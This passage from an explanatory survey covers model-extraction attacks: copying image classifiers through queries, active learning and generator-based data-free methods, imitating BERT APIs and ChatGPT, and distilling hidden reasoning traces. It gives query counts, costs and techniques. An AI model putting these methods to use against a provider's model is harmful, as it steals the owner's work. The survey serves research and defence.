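| Crosswalks in satellite images, 2 classes | 95.8% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

The object result is less surprising than it looks because the target recognised things like birds, cats and ships, and ImageNet has many photographs of all three. Expressions are a harder test of unrelated data, and there the copy lost 5.7 points. The attacker also had some advantages, since every copy had the same architecture as its target and started from a network already trained on a related task, which for expressions was face recognition.

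Correia-Silva and his co-authors also copied Microsoft's commercial emotion-recognition service. Labelling all the unrelated images took almost four days and cost $342.07. The service scored only 35.1% on their test, and the copy had 97.3% of that accuracy, so it was wrong about two times in three. Sending 65,660 images of faces cost $6.57 and produced a slightly better copy, which scored 35.4%.

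The following year, *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) attacked models with many more classes and used far fewer queries. It aimed to steal a model's function while assuming as little as possible about the model. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the four targets classified general objects, 200 bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. Random images from a different source were enough to train a good copy, even one with a different architecture. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz also made what they call a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service for as little as $30.

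The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* doesn't know the target's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines the attack, points out that the attacker still needs the complete set of probabilities for every image and a public pretrained network to start from. The survey adds that a copy with a different architecture did well, provided the target had also started from a pretrained network. That is a reasonable assumption for many commercial classifiers, but it means the attacker starts with much of what the target has learned about images.

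The choice of photographs matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier that sorted CIFAR-10's photographs into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy.

| Images sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Best accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other objects | 93.5% |
| Street-view house numbers | 66.6% |
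| Handwritten digits | 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 come from the same larger collection, so the most successful attacker had data very similar to the owner's. But querying a house-number classifier with pure noise still produced a copy that scored over 84%, most of the original's accuracy. The researchers suggest that reading digits is simple enough to learn from almost any inputs. Papernot and colleagues had no success with noise on handwritten digits, so the result evidently depends on both the task and the set-up.

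### Choosing the most useful queries

An attacker who has a million photographs but can afford only 30,000 queries has to choose which photographs to send to the target model. Machine-learning researchers already had methods for a similar problem, called active learning, in which the learning program selects the examples worth paying a person to label. In an extraction attack, the target model provides the labels instead.

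*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) made the connection formal. It compared an attacker who knows nothing about the data distribution with a learner that constructs its own examples, as in one branch of active learning. Any algorithm from that branch can serve as an extraction attack. For instance, Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for learning decision trees works unchanged as an attack that steals them. A proof that no algorithm can learn some type of model from a few constructed examples also helps defenders, because it limits what an attacker can do.

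*A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied active learning to existing public data, a method later known as ActiveThief. The attacker has a pool of 100,000 items, from ImageNet for image classifiers or from Wikipedia for text classifiers, and can send 30,000 of them to the target model. The attacker first sends a random selection and trains a copy on the labels the target returns. The copy then classifies the whole pool, which uses no queries, and the attacker uses its predictions to choose the next batch to send.

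The attacker can send the images about which the copy is least certain. An image to which the copy gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is more useful to send than one with 0.99 and 0.01, because the target's answer is harder to predict. The attacker can also calculate how much each image must change to flip the copy's label, then send the images that need the smallest change, since they lie closest to the copy's boundary. The framework also combines strategies.

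With label-only access, the copies agreed with their targets 4.70 times as often on image tasks as copies trained on the same number of noise queries, and 2.11 times as often on text tasks. These averages reveal little about active learning itself. Noise is a very weak baseline on difficult image tasks, and a copy that matched a ten-class target 10% of the time would still reach only 47% after a 4.70-fold improvement. The attacker also both replaces noise with real photographs and selects among them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The researchers knew the target's architecture in their main experiments, though they report that the attack doesn't require this.

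*Knockoff Nets* also has an adaptive version, based on reinforcement learning. The attacker gives each choice of images a reward and then favours the kinds that received the highest rewards. If the reward is based on the loss, for example, the attacker sends more of the images on which the copy still differs from the target. Orekondy and colleagues claim that the adaptive version saves queries only in certain settings, so random selection from a good collection is often a strong alternative.

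*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of the reported success of these attacks to the data the attackers already had, rather than to clever querying. Some papers report stealing a classifier with one or two thousand queries, while active learning researchers, who work on the same problem, report less impressive results. The paper therefore recommends testing attackers who have little or no relevant data. The crosswalk experiment in *Copycat CNN* fits this argument, because an attacker who ignored the target and trained on labelled images from other continents would have had 92.8% accuracy, and the best copy reached only 95.1%.

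Researchers don't always follow that advice. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses adaptive *Knockoff Nets* as one of its two reference attacks. It splits each data set into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing, so the attacker's data come from the same source as the owner's.

### Generating inputs without any data

In 2020, two groups removed the need for real images by also training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker sends these images to the target, then trains the copy to match the target's outputs and the generator to produce images on which the two disagree. As the copy improves in one region of the input space, training shifts the generator toward images the copy still gets wrong.

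Training the generator is the difficult part. The attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed, and this depends partly on the target's internal slopes, which the service doesn't reveal. Both attacks estimate the slopes from pairs of nearby queries, as the attacks on ReLU networks do. The attacker moves the image a short way in each of *m* random directions *u*ⱼ, measures how the disagreement changes, and averages the results:

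estimated gradient = (*d*/*m*) Σⱼ [(*L*(*x* + ε*u*ⱼ) − *L*(*x*))/ε] *u*ⱼ

where *d* is the number of pixel values and ε is the length of the step. A generator may have millions of weights, and estimating a slope for each would take far too many queries. A small colour image has only 3,072 values. The attacker estimates the slopes for those and then calculates exactly how the generator's weights affect them, since the generator runs on the attacker's own computer.

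Kariyappa and his co-authors used ten directions in their attack, MAZE. Each round took 2,048 queries, 1,408 to train the generator and only 640 to train the copy. The attack also retrains the copy on stored queries from earlier rounds. This takes no new queries, keeps the copy from losing what it learned earlier, and raised the copy's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

*MAZE* compares its attack with its own runs of earlier attacks. The MAZE attack had a budget of 30 million queries. *Knockoff Nets* used one public image collection per target, which means 50,000 or 60,000 queries, and Papernot's method started with 100 real images and ran six rounds of augmentation.

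| Target | Target's accuracy | MAZE | *Knockoff Nets* | Papernot's method | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.04% | 82.9% | 47.26% | 62.65% | 37.59% |
| House numbers | 95.25% | 94.32% | 92.77% | 17.16% | 77.68% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 97.43% | 88.31% | 89.86% | 12.80% | 18.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 82.56% | 25.11% | 10.00% |

MAZE beat *Knockoff Nets* on three of the four targets, but used at least 500 times as many queries. The clothing result also depends on a poor choice of images, because the *Knockoff Nets* attacker sent handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, both groups tried sending CIFAR-100 images, and Truong and colleagues, who attacked a somewhat better target, got a copy with 93.5% accuracy. A good public image collection can therefore produce a better copy than a generator, with far fewer queries.

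Truong and his co-authors changed two parts of the generator attack. The first was the loss. Near a perfect match, the KL divergence behaves like the square of the gap between the two models, so its slope shrinks as the copy improves and the generator has less to learn from. They replaced it with the sum of the absolute differences between the models' logits, whose slope doesn't shrink in this way. On CIFAR-10, this raised the copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

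The new loss is calculated from logits, but the service returns probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities equal the logits minus an unknown constant. The researchers found that the logits of three common architectures average very close to zero for each image, so subtracting the average logarithm from each logarithm recovers the logits with an error of around 10⁻⁵. Without this correction, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

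The second change was to estimate each gradient from a single random direction. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, one random direction is nearly at a right angle to the true gradient, so the estimate is very poor. But the pair of queries shows whether to move forwards or backwards along that direction, which was enough to train the copy. When the researchers reversed half of the estimates, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. Using one direction leaves 71% of the queries for training the copy, compared with 31% for ten directions. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

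With 20 million queries, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 88.1%, compared with the target's 95.5%. Copying a house-number classifier took 2 million queries, and the copy scored 95.2%, compared with the target's 96.2%. These counts exclude the queries used to find good training settings, to which the attack may be sensitive.

The two groups report different results for MAZE. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it on their own CIFAR-10 target and reached only 45.6%, far below the published figure. They say the MAZE team declined to share its code. They used a different target and 20 million queries rather than 30 million, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. Their own attack reached 89.9% with 30 million queries, almost the same as the figure published for MAZE. The claim that their attack is much better than MAZE therefore rests on a reproduction that may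 have missed something.

An attack that generates its own images needs far fewer queries if the attacker also has a few real ones. Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attacker 100 examples from the target's training data, about 0.2% of the total, and trained the generator to imitate them while still producing images on which the substitute and the target disagreed. The generated images began to resemble garments and traffic signs. To reach 90% of the target's accuracy, the attack on the traffic-sign model took 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million, and the attack on the CIFAR-10 model took 10 million instead of 30 million.

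Even these reduced query budgets are large. At the price Microsoft charged Correia-Silva and his co-authors, 20 million queries would cost about $2,000, and at the speed they achieved, the attack would take 23 days. So many strange images might also attract the provider's attention. For a task like CIFAR-10, training a classifier on public data would be far easier, so the attack makes sense only when the owner's data are rare and nothing similar is available.

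Both attacks also need probabilities, because an attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) cites later attacks designed for label-only access and for limited queries, and itself addresses the instability of data-free training.

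## How close does a substitute come to the original?

A substitute can match or exceed its target's accuracy and still make different mistakes. How closely it imitates the target depends partly on the queries and partly on the images and pretrained networks the attacker already has.

### A target trained on a billion photographs

Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram photographs that the attacker couldn't obtain. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 84.2% of test images and in its top five for 97.2%. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, without their labels, and sent the classifier either all of them or a tenth.

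ImageNet's labels are public, so the researchers could also train a model on them without querying the target. The table gives results for the larger of their two substitute architectures. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the copy's five highest-ranked classes, and top-5 fidelity presumably uses the target's label in place of the correct class.

| Labelled images | Other images | Source of labels | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
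|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | unused | ImageNet | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 10% | unused | target | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 10% | used without labels | ImageNet | 85.10% | 86.29% |
| 10% | used without labels | target | 86.17% | 88.16% |
| 100% | – | ImageNet | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 100% | – | target | 94.26% | 96.24% |

The target's answers improved every copy, but far less than the training photographs did. A model that had never queried the target agreed with it on 95.11% of images by the top-5 measure, and 1.3 million queries added only 1.13 points. Top-5 figures make the copies look closer to the target than they are. When only the first choice counts, the best copy trained on a tenth of the labels apparently scored 64.5%, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on the same share of ImageNet's labels and 84.2% for the target.

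### Learning from images the attacker never sends

The rows with unlabelled images use semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The attacker rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the copy to predict the angle as well as the class. The attacker knows the angle without querying the target, and learning to predict it teaches the copy something about the objects pictured, such as which way up a dog should be.

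On smaller images, the attack used MixMatch, a stronger method. The half-trained copy predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and the attacker trains it on those predictions along with the target's outputs. The targets scored 97.36% on house numbers and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Target | Method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
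|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | queried images only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | queried images only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced better copies than 4,000 queries did without it. Truong and colleagues, whose attack generated its own images, needed 20 million queries, 80,000 times as many as the MixMatch attack, to reach 88.1% on a similar CIFAR-10 target. But the MixMatch attacker had the target's entire training set without the labels. Someone in that position could pay people to label 250 images instead of querying the target.

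### Why two training runs differ

Jagielski and colleagues argue that training can't produce an exact copy, because even two runs on identical data give different models. The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. The graphics processor (GPU) also adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding can then change the sum. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the GPU rounds after each step from left to right, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Over a long training run, such differences can grow until they change the labels the model gives to some images.

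To measure the effect, the researchers used a target model to label the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, then trained ten copies on the same labels under each of four conditions.

| Randomness held fixed | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
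| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

The paper describes these percentages both as agreement among the copies and as each copy's fidelity to the target. In the first row, only the GPU's rounding could vary, but the models still disagreed on 6.3% of test images. They disagreed far more on adversarial examples, which matter most to someone using a copy for reconnaissance.

The researchers conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set couldn't exceed about 93.4% fidelity, but that limit applies only to this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 95% fidelity on Fashion-MNIST from ordinary training, and 96.5% when the service also returns gradients and the copy learns to match them. MixMatch reached 97.61% on house numbers.

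The argument behind the number is sounder. If two models trained on the same answers label an image differently, those answers didn't determine its label. The attacker can get that label with another query, but can't query every possible input. Models rarely disagree on typical images. By some measures of how typical an image is, nearly all of 90 trained models agreed on the most typical half of the test set.

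### A theorem about random networks

A second argument, from learning theory, concerns algorithms that see only averages of their data. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard definition of the statistical query model, in which a learner asks for the probability that a labelled example has some property and gets an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. An average over roughly 1/τ² random examples is accurate enough, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, fits this model because each step follows the average slope of the loss over many examples.

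Averages are little help if the target could be any of a large number of nearly uncorrelated functions, because almost every average is the same whichever function is the target. With *d* such functions, a learner that does even slightly better than guessing must either ask at least ½*d*^(1/3) questions or get answers accurate to within the reciprocal of that number. For a trillion functions, it must either ask at least 5,000 questions or get answers accurate to within 1/5,000.

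*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das et al., 2019) studies networks with random weights whose neurons output only a sign, plus or minus. As depth increases, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent, and the network becomes exponentially harder to learn. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn these networks once their depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to many other activation functions, for networks whose width grows with their depth.

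Jagielski and colleagues infer from a theorem about deep random networks that most attacks based on training will be inefficient. The theorem doesn't support that inference for trained targets. Gradient descent found the target's weights from a finite set of examples, so the target's behaviour on its task can't be as hard to learn as a deep random network's. Das and colleagues also found in experiments that shallower random networks were learnable. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that compare individual outputs, such as those that solve for weights from the bends of a ReLU network.

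### Training as a repair for direct recovery

Jagielski and his co-authors also combined the two approaches. Their direct attack on networks with one hidden layer estimated slopes from pairs of outputs, and about one estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. One wrong weight also throws off the neuron's bias, which the attacker calculates from the weights.

The earlier neuron, with weights 2 and −1 and a bend through (0, 1), had a bias of 1. If the attacker measures the second weight as −1.5, they will calculate a bias of 1.5. At (1, 0) the second weight has no effect, but the wrong bias makes the copy's sum 3.5 instead of 3.

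The hybrid attack keeps the recovered first-layer weights **A** and biases **b**, and trains only a correction **c** to the biases and the weights **V** and biases **v** of the last layer:

*g*(**x**) = **V** ReLU(**Ax** + **b** + **c**) + **v**

For a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, this leaves fewer than 1,500 numbers to train instead of about 100,000. The table shows fidelity on MNIST's test images.

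| Parameters | Queries | Direct recovery | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% | – |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% | – |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | – | 99.31% |

In the worst case the researchers describe, training raised a 128-neuron copy's fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. It is unclear where this case comes from, because the direct attack averaged 99.98% over five runs on networks of that size, and a single run at 80% would have pulled the average down to 96% or lower.

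Every adversarial example computed on the hybrid copies also fooled the targets, compared with 79% to 84% of those computed on the digit substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained against MetaMind. The two experiments used different targets and different ways of altering the images, but a near-exact copy is clearly better for reconnaissance. It also takes far more queries for its size. About 130,000 queries produced a rough copy of the 193-million-parameter classifier, while direct recovery used slightly more for a network with 12,500 parameters.

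### What decides success

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested which of an attacker's advantages matter most. They trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. The substitutes varied in architecture, image source, number of queries (1,000 to 45,000) and query selection method. One target was SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet.

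The target's accuracy mattered more than earlier work had recognised. In this table, each copy has the same architecture as its target, and the attacker sent each target 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where target is right | Agreement where target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.27% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
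| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Fidelity is the average of the last two columns, weighted by how often the target is right and how often it is wrong. For the second row, 0.9361 × 98.44% + 0.0639 × 21.13% = 93.50%. Copies reproduce the target's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes, so a target that makes few mistakes is easier to imitate.

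A copy's fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, although the researchers call that accuracy a limit on fidelity. This happens whenever the mistakes the two models share outnumber the inputs that only the target classifies correctly. In their results, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet had a fidelity of 91.95%, just above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%.

The copy in the second row is three points more accurate than its target. The copy started from a pretrained network, but the target didn't. The attacker also sent images from the target's training set, and the target probably labelled nearly all of them correctly, so the copy saw few mistakes to imitate. The results with CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes, partly fit this explanation. ResNet-34 copies trained on CINIC-10 matched 42% of the from-scratch ResNet-34's mistakes, twice as many as before. But for the pretrained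 target, the figure fell from 51% to 42%.

A substitute gains less from matching or exceeding the target's complexity than earlier papers claimed. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute reached 82.50% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while a ResNet-34 substitute reached 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 93.40% and 93.50%. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an architecture to suit the amount and difficulty of the attacker's data.

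Their advice on pretraining is less convincing. They recommend training the copy the same way as the target, because SimpleNet copies, which were always trained from scratch, did better against targets also trained from scratch. The gap was 17 points with computer-generated images. But the pretrained ResNet-34 copies beat the SimpleNet copies against all three targets at every number of queries. The study didn't train any substitute architecture both ways, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

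The attacker's images had a large and consistent effect. These are the fidelities of ResNet-18 copies of the from-scratch ResNet-34, with randomly chosen queries.

| Images sent | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the target's own data) | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 (same classes) | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Generated images | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

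A copy trained on a thousand of the target's own images matched the target more closely than one trained on 45,000 generated images. Attackers may also misjudge their success, because they can test a copy only on images they have. On held-out generated images, the 45,000-query copy agreed with the target 92.94% of the time, nearly 16 points more than on real test images. The CINIC-10 copy agreed with the target less often on the attacker's images (77.88%) than on the real test images (89.64%). The attacker had different images of the same kinds of object in only 18% of the 44 earlier papers the researchers reviewed, although such images are often easy to find.

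Choosing queries by active learning helped most from 10,000 queries upwards, because with fewer the copy was often too poor to help identify informative images. At 10,000 queries, active learning raised the fidelity of the copy trained on generated images from 73.40% to 78.55%. Earlier attacks without real images had generally used millions of queries, and the researchers conclude that so many aren't necessary. Two of those earlier attacks still did better with label-only access, reaching 84.51% and 87.93% accuracy with 8 million queries. The attack with fewer queries also relied on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator already trained on real photographs. The attacker also had to know the class names to write prompts such as "duck photo".

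### Why published attacks are hard to compare

A copy with 90% accuracy might be a serious attack or a trivial one, depending on what the attacker started with. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by the attacker's knowledge. They distinguished four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the copy shares the target's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. They consider it fair to compare attacks only within the same combination. The most popular combination had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none.

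Even these categories are uncertain, because papers use the same words differently. Some call data "original" only if the target was trained on those exact images, while others include any images from the same source. "Data-free" can mean that the attacker used no real images, or only that the copy was never trained on any. Only seven of the 47 papers mention whether the target was pretrained.

Measures of success also vary, and none appears in all 47 papers. Adversarial transfer has no standard test. In the 12 papers whose settings the researchers compared, the largest permitted change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. The two parallel linear classifiers described earlier could score 0% or 100%, depending on the size of the shift.

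The evidence also comes from a narrow set of tasks. All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and none attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. It isn't known whether attacks that use more than 100 queries per training image on CIFAR-10's tiny images would work on high-resolution ones. Query limits in practice are uncertain too. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which most deployed models allowed no outside queries. Unlimited access was the next most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 100 queries.

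Under one proposed set of rules for future work, researchers should state before an experiment what the attacker knows about the target's data, outputs and architecture, which models are pretrained, and how many queries the attacker can send. They should also check whether the attacker's images overlap with the target's. They should report the substitute's accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's accuracy, on an unaltered test set. They should compare an attack only with others that assume the same knowledge, relate its query count to the size of the target or its training set, and test each component's contribution separately. They should also try attacks against real services and current defences, publish their code and failures, and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

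If an attacker needs the target to label a validation set, those queries should ideally count towards the total. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports fidelity on 5,000 validation images, which the target had to label, so by this rule its 1,000-query attacks would count as 6,000.

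## Can a large language model be copied from its answers?

The substitutes described so far mostly copied classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A large language model returns text, and an attacker can train another language model on that text. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student" model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, which happens within one company or under a licence that permits it.

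### What changes when the answer is text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the teacher's answer. The student assigns a probability *g* to each of these tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training lowers the loss

*L* = −Σₜ ln *g*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the label-only loss from substitute training, summed over the answer's tokens. If the answer has two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.302. A 500-token answer therefore gives the attacker 500 labels for one query, but usually not the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it didn't output. A developer distilling its own model can often train on those probabilities too, and knows the teacher's architecture and training data.

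Agreement with the target is harder to define for text than for labels, because a language model usually picks tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt in different ways. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, compared pairs of answers that ChatGPT gave to the same prompts. The pairs scored only 49.2 on a measure of shared words, so even a perfect copy of ChatGPT would score about 49 against the original.

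Also, no data set covers everything a chatbot can do. Someone copying a classifier of bird species can send it photographs of birds, but a chatbot's users ask for legal summaries, computer programs and birthday poems. An attacker can imitate the target on one task or try to imitate it on every task, which requires very varied prompts and a student that generalises from them as the teacher would. Most companies that distil a rival's model want certain skills from it and don't need to copy its mistakes, so in the terms used earlier they are thieves rather than attackers doing reconnaissance.

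Before distillation begins, the student is usually a language model that can already write grammatically, state many facts and do some programming. The attacker is adding to an existing model, which makes it hard to tell how much of the student's ability came from the target. The same problem arises with image classifiers that start from a pretrained network.

### Text classifiers copied with nonsense

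Krishna, Tomar and colleagues had already shown the value of a good starting point in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), where they copied models built on BERT. BERT is a pretrained language model published by Google, which developers adapted to their own tasks by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. The attacker fine-tuned the same public model on the target's answers, without any of the target's training data.

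The queries were either random words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks with two inputs, the researchers added simple rules. For example, to question a model that finds answers in a passage, they picked random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. The costs below are estimates based on Google's prices, and the results list each copy's accuracy first, then its agreement with the target.

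| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
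| Answering yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% / 84.7% |

F1 measures how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%, and the $5 copy gained only a third of the target's advantage over that strategy. Hiding the probabilities made little difference. With labels alone, the accuracy of the copy that judged whether a sentence was positive fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

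People could make little sense of the nonsense questions. Krishna and his co-authors trained five versions of the passage model and selected questions on which all five agreed. Human annotators matched the models' answers on 22% or 23% of these questions, compared with 77% of real ones. They mostly guessed from words that the question shared with the passage. The models' answers must have contained more information than these guesses, since students trained on the models' answers could answer real questions.

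Much of the students' skill came from pretraining. The researchers repeated the attack with QANet, a small network without BERT's pretraining. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with the target's answers, so it was large enough to do the task reasonably well. When trained on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 58.9, while BERT scored 86.1 on the same queries. XLNet, a stronger pretrained model with a different design from the target's, scored 89.2. An attacker therefore gains more from a strong starting model than from matching the target's architecture.

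None of these copies was close to functionally equivalent to its target. On new nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, the copy's answers had an overlap score of only 59.2 with the target's, although the copy had trained on questions of exactly that type.

In 2020 Wallace, Stern and Song extended imitation to machine translation systems, which return whole sentences instead of labels. Gudibande and his co-authors cite this as evidence that imitation works, but argue that the result doesn't extend to ChatGPT. They describe the earlier targets as models trained from scratch, whose main secret was the company's training data. The BERT targets were instead built on BERT, which was public. ChatGPT's pretrained model was secret and stronger than any open model an imitator could start from.

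### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported performance close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training their own imitators from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion).

Their general training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord, a messaging service. They collected all of it without sending OpenAI any queries. The largest training run used 150 million tokens.

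Crowd workers then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

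The raters had evidently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. ChatGPT itself used a list again on 83% of second attempts. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. When an imitator was asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, it gave an overview, a list and a summary in the same order as ChatGPT, but almost everything in its answer was wrong.

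Imitating a single task worked much better. The researchers gave ChatGPT sample questions from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Before imitation | After general imitation | After task-specific imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
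| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. The test requires an exact match, so a model trained to reply in a few words scores better than one trained to write friendly paragraphs, even if both have learned the same facts. The student could hardly have learned most of the facts in the test from the 6,000 examples.

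The title of Gudibande and colleagues' paper is broader than its results. They showed that training on up to 150 million tokens of general conversation didn't give LLaMA ChatGPT's knowledge. They argue that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. If so, a stronger student model could gain much more from imitation than LLaMA did. They also acknowledge that they used simple methods to collect data and didn't try reinforcement learning.

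### Learning from the working

Newer language models often write out their working before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. The answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is 408, but the trace might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408", which shows a method the student can use on other numbers.

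Providers commonly hide a model's exact reasoning trace or show only a summary. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that traces can contain information the answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data. Anthropic likewise describes transcripts of its Claude models' reasoning as the most valuable data for distillers, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

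A controlled experiment with two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family supports this for mathematics. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model about half its size. Removing the teacher's reasoning from the training data lowered the student's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming scores didn't fall, possibly because a finished program already shows most of the steps needed to solve the problem.

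A student trained on bare answers may stop working through problems it could already solve, so part of the 36-point gap may come from harm done by the shorter answers rather than ability transferred by the traces. Comparing against the student's score before any distillation would be a better measure of the transfer. The result also comes from two related models, and a student from another family might respond differently.

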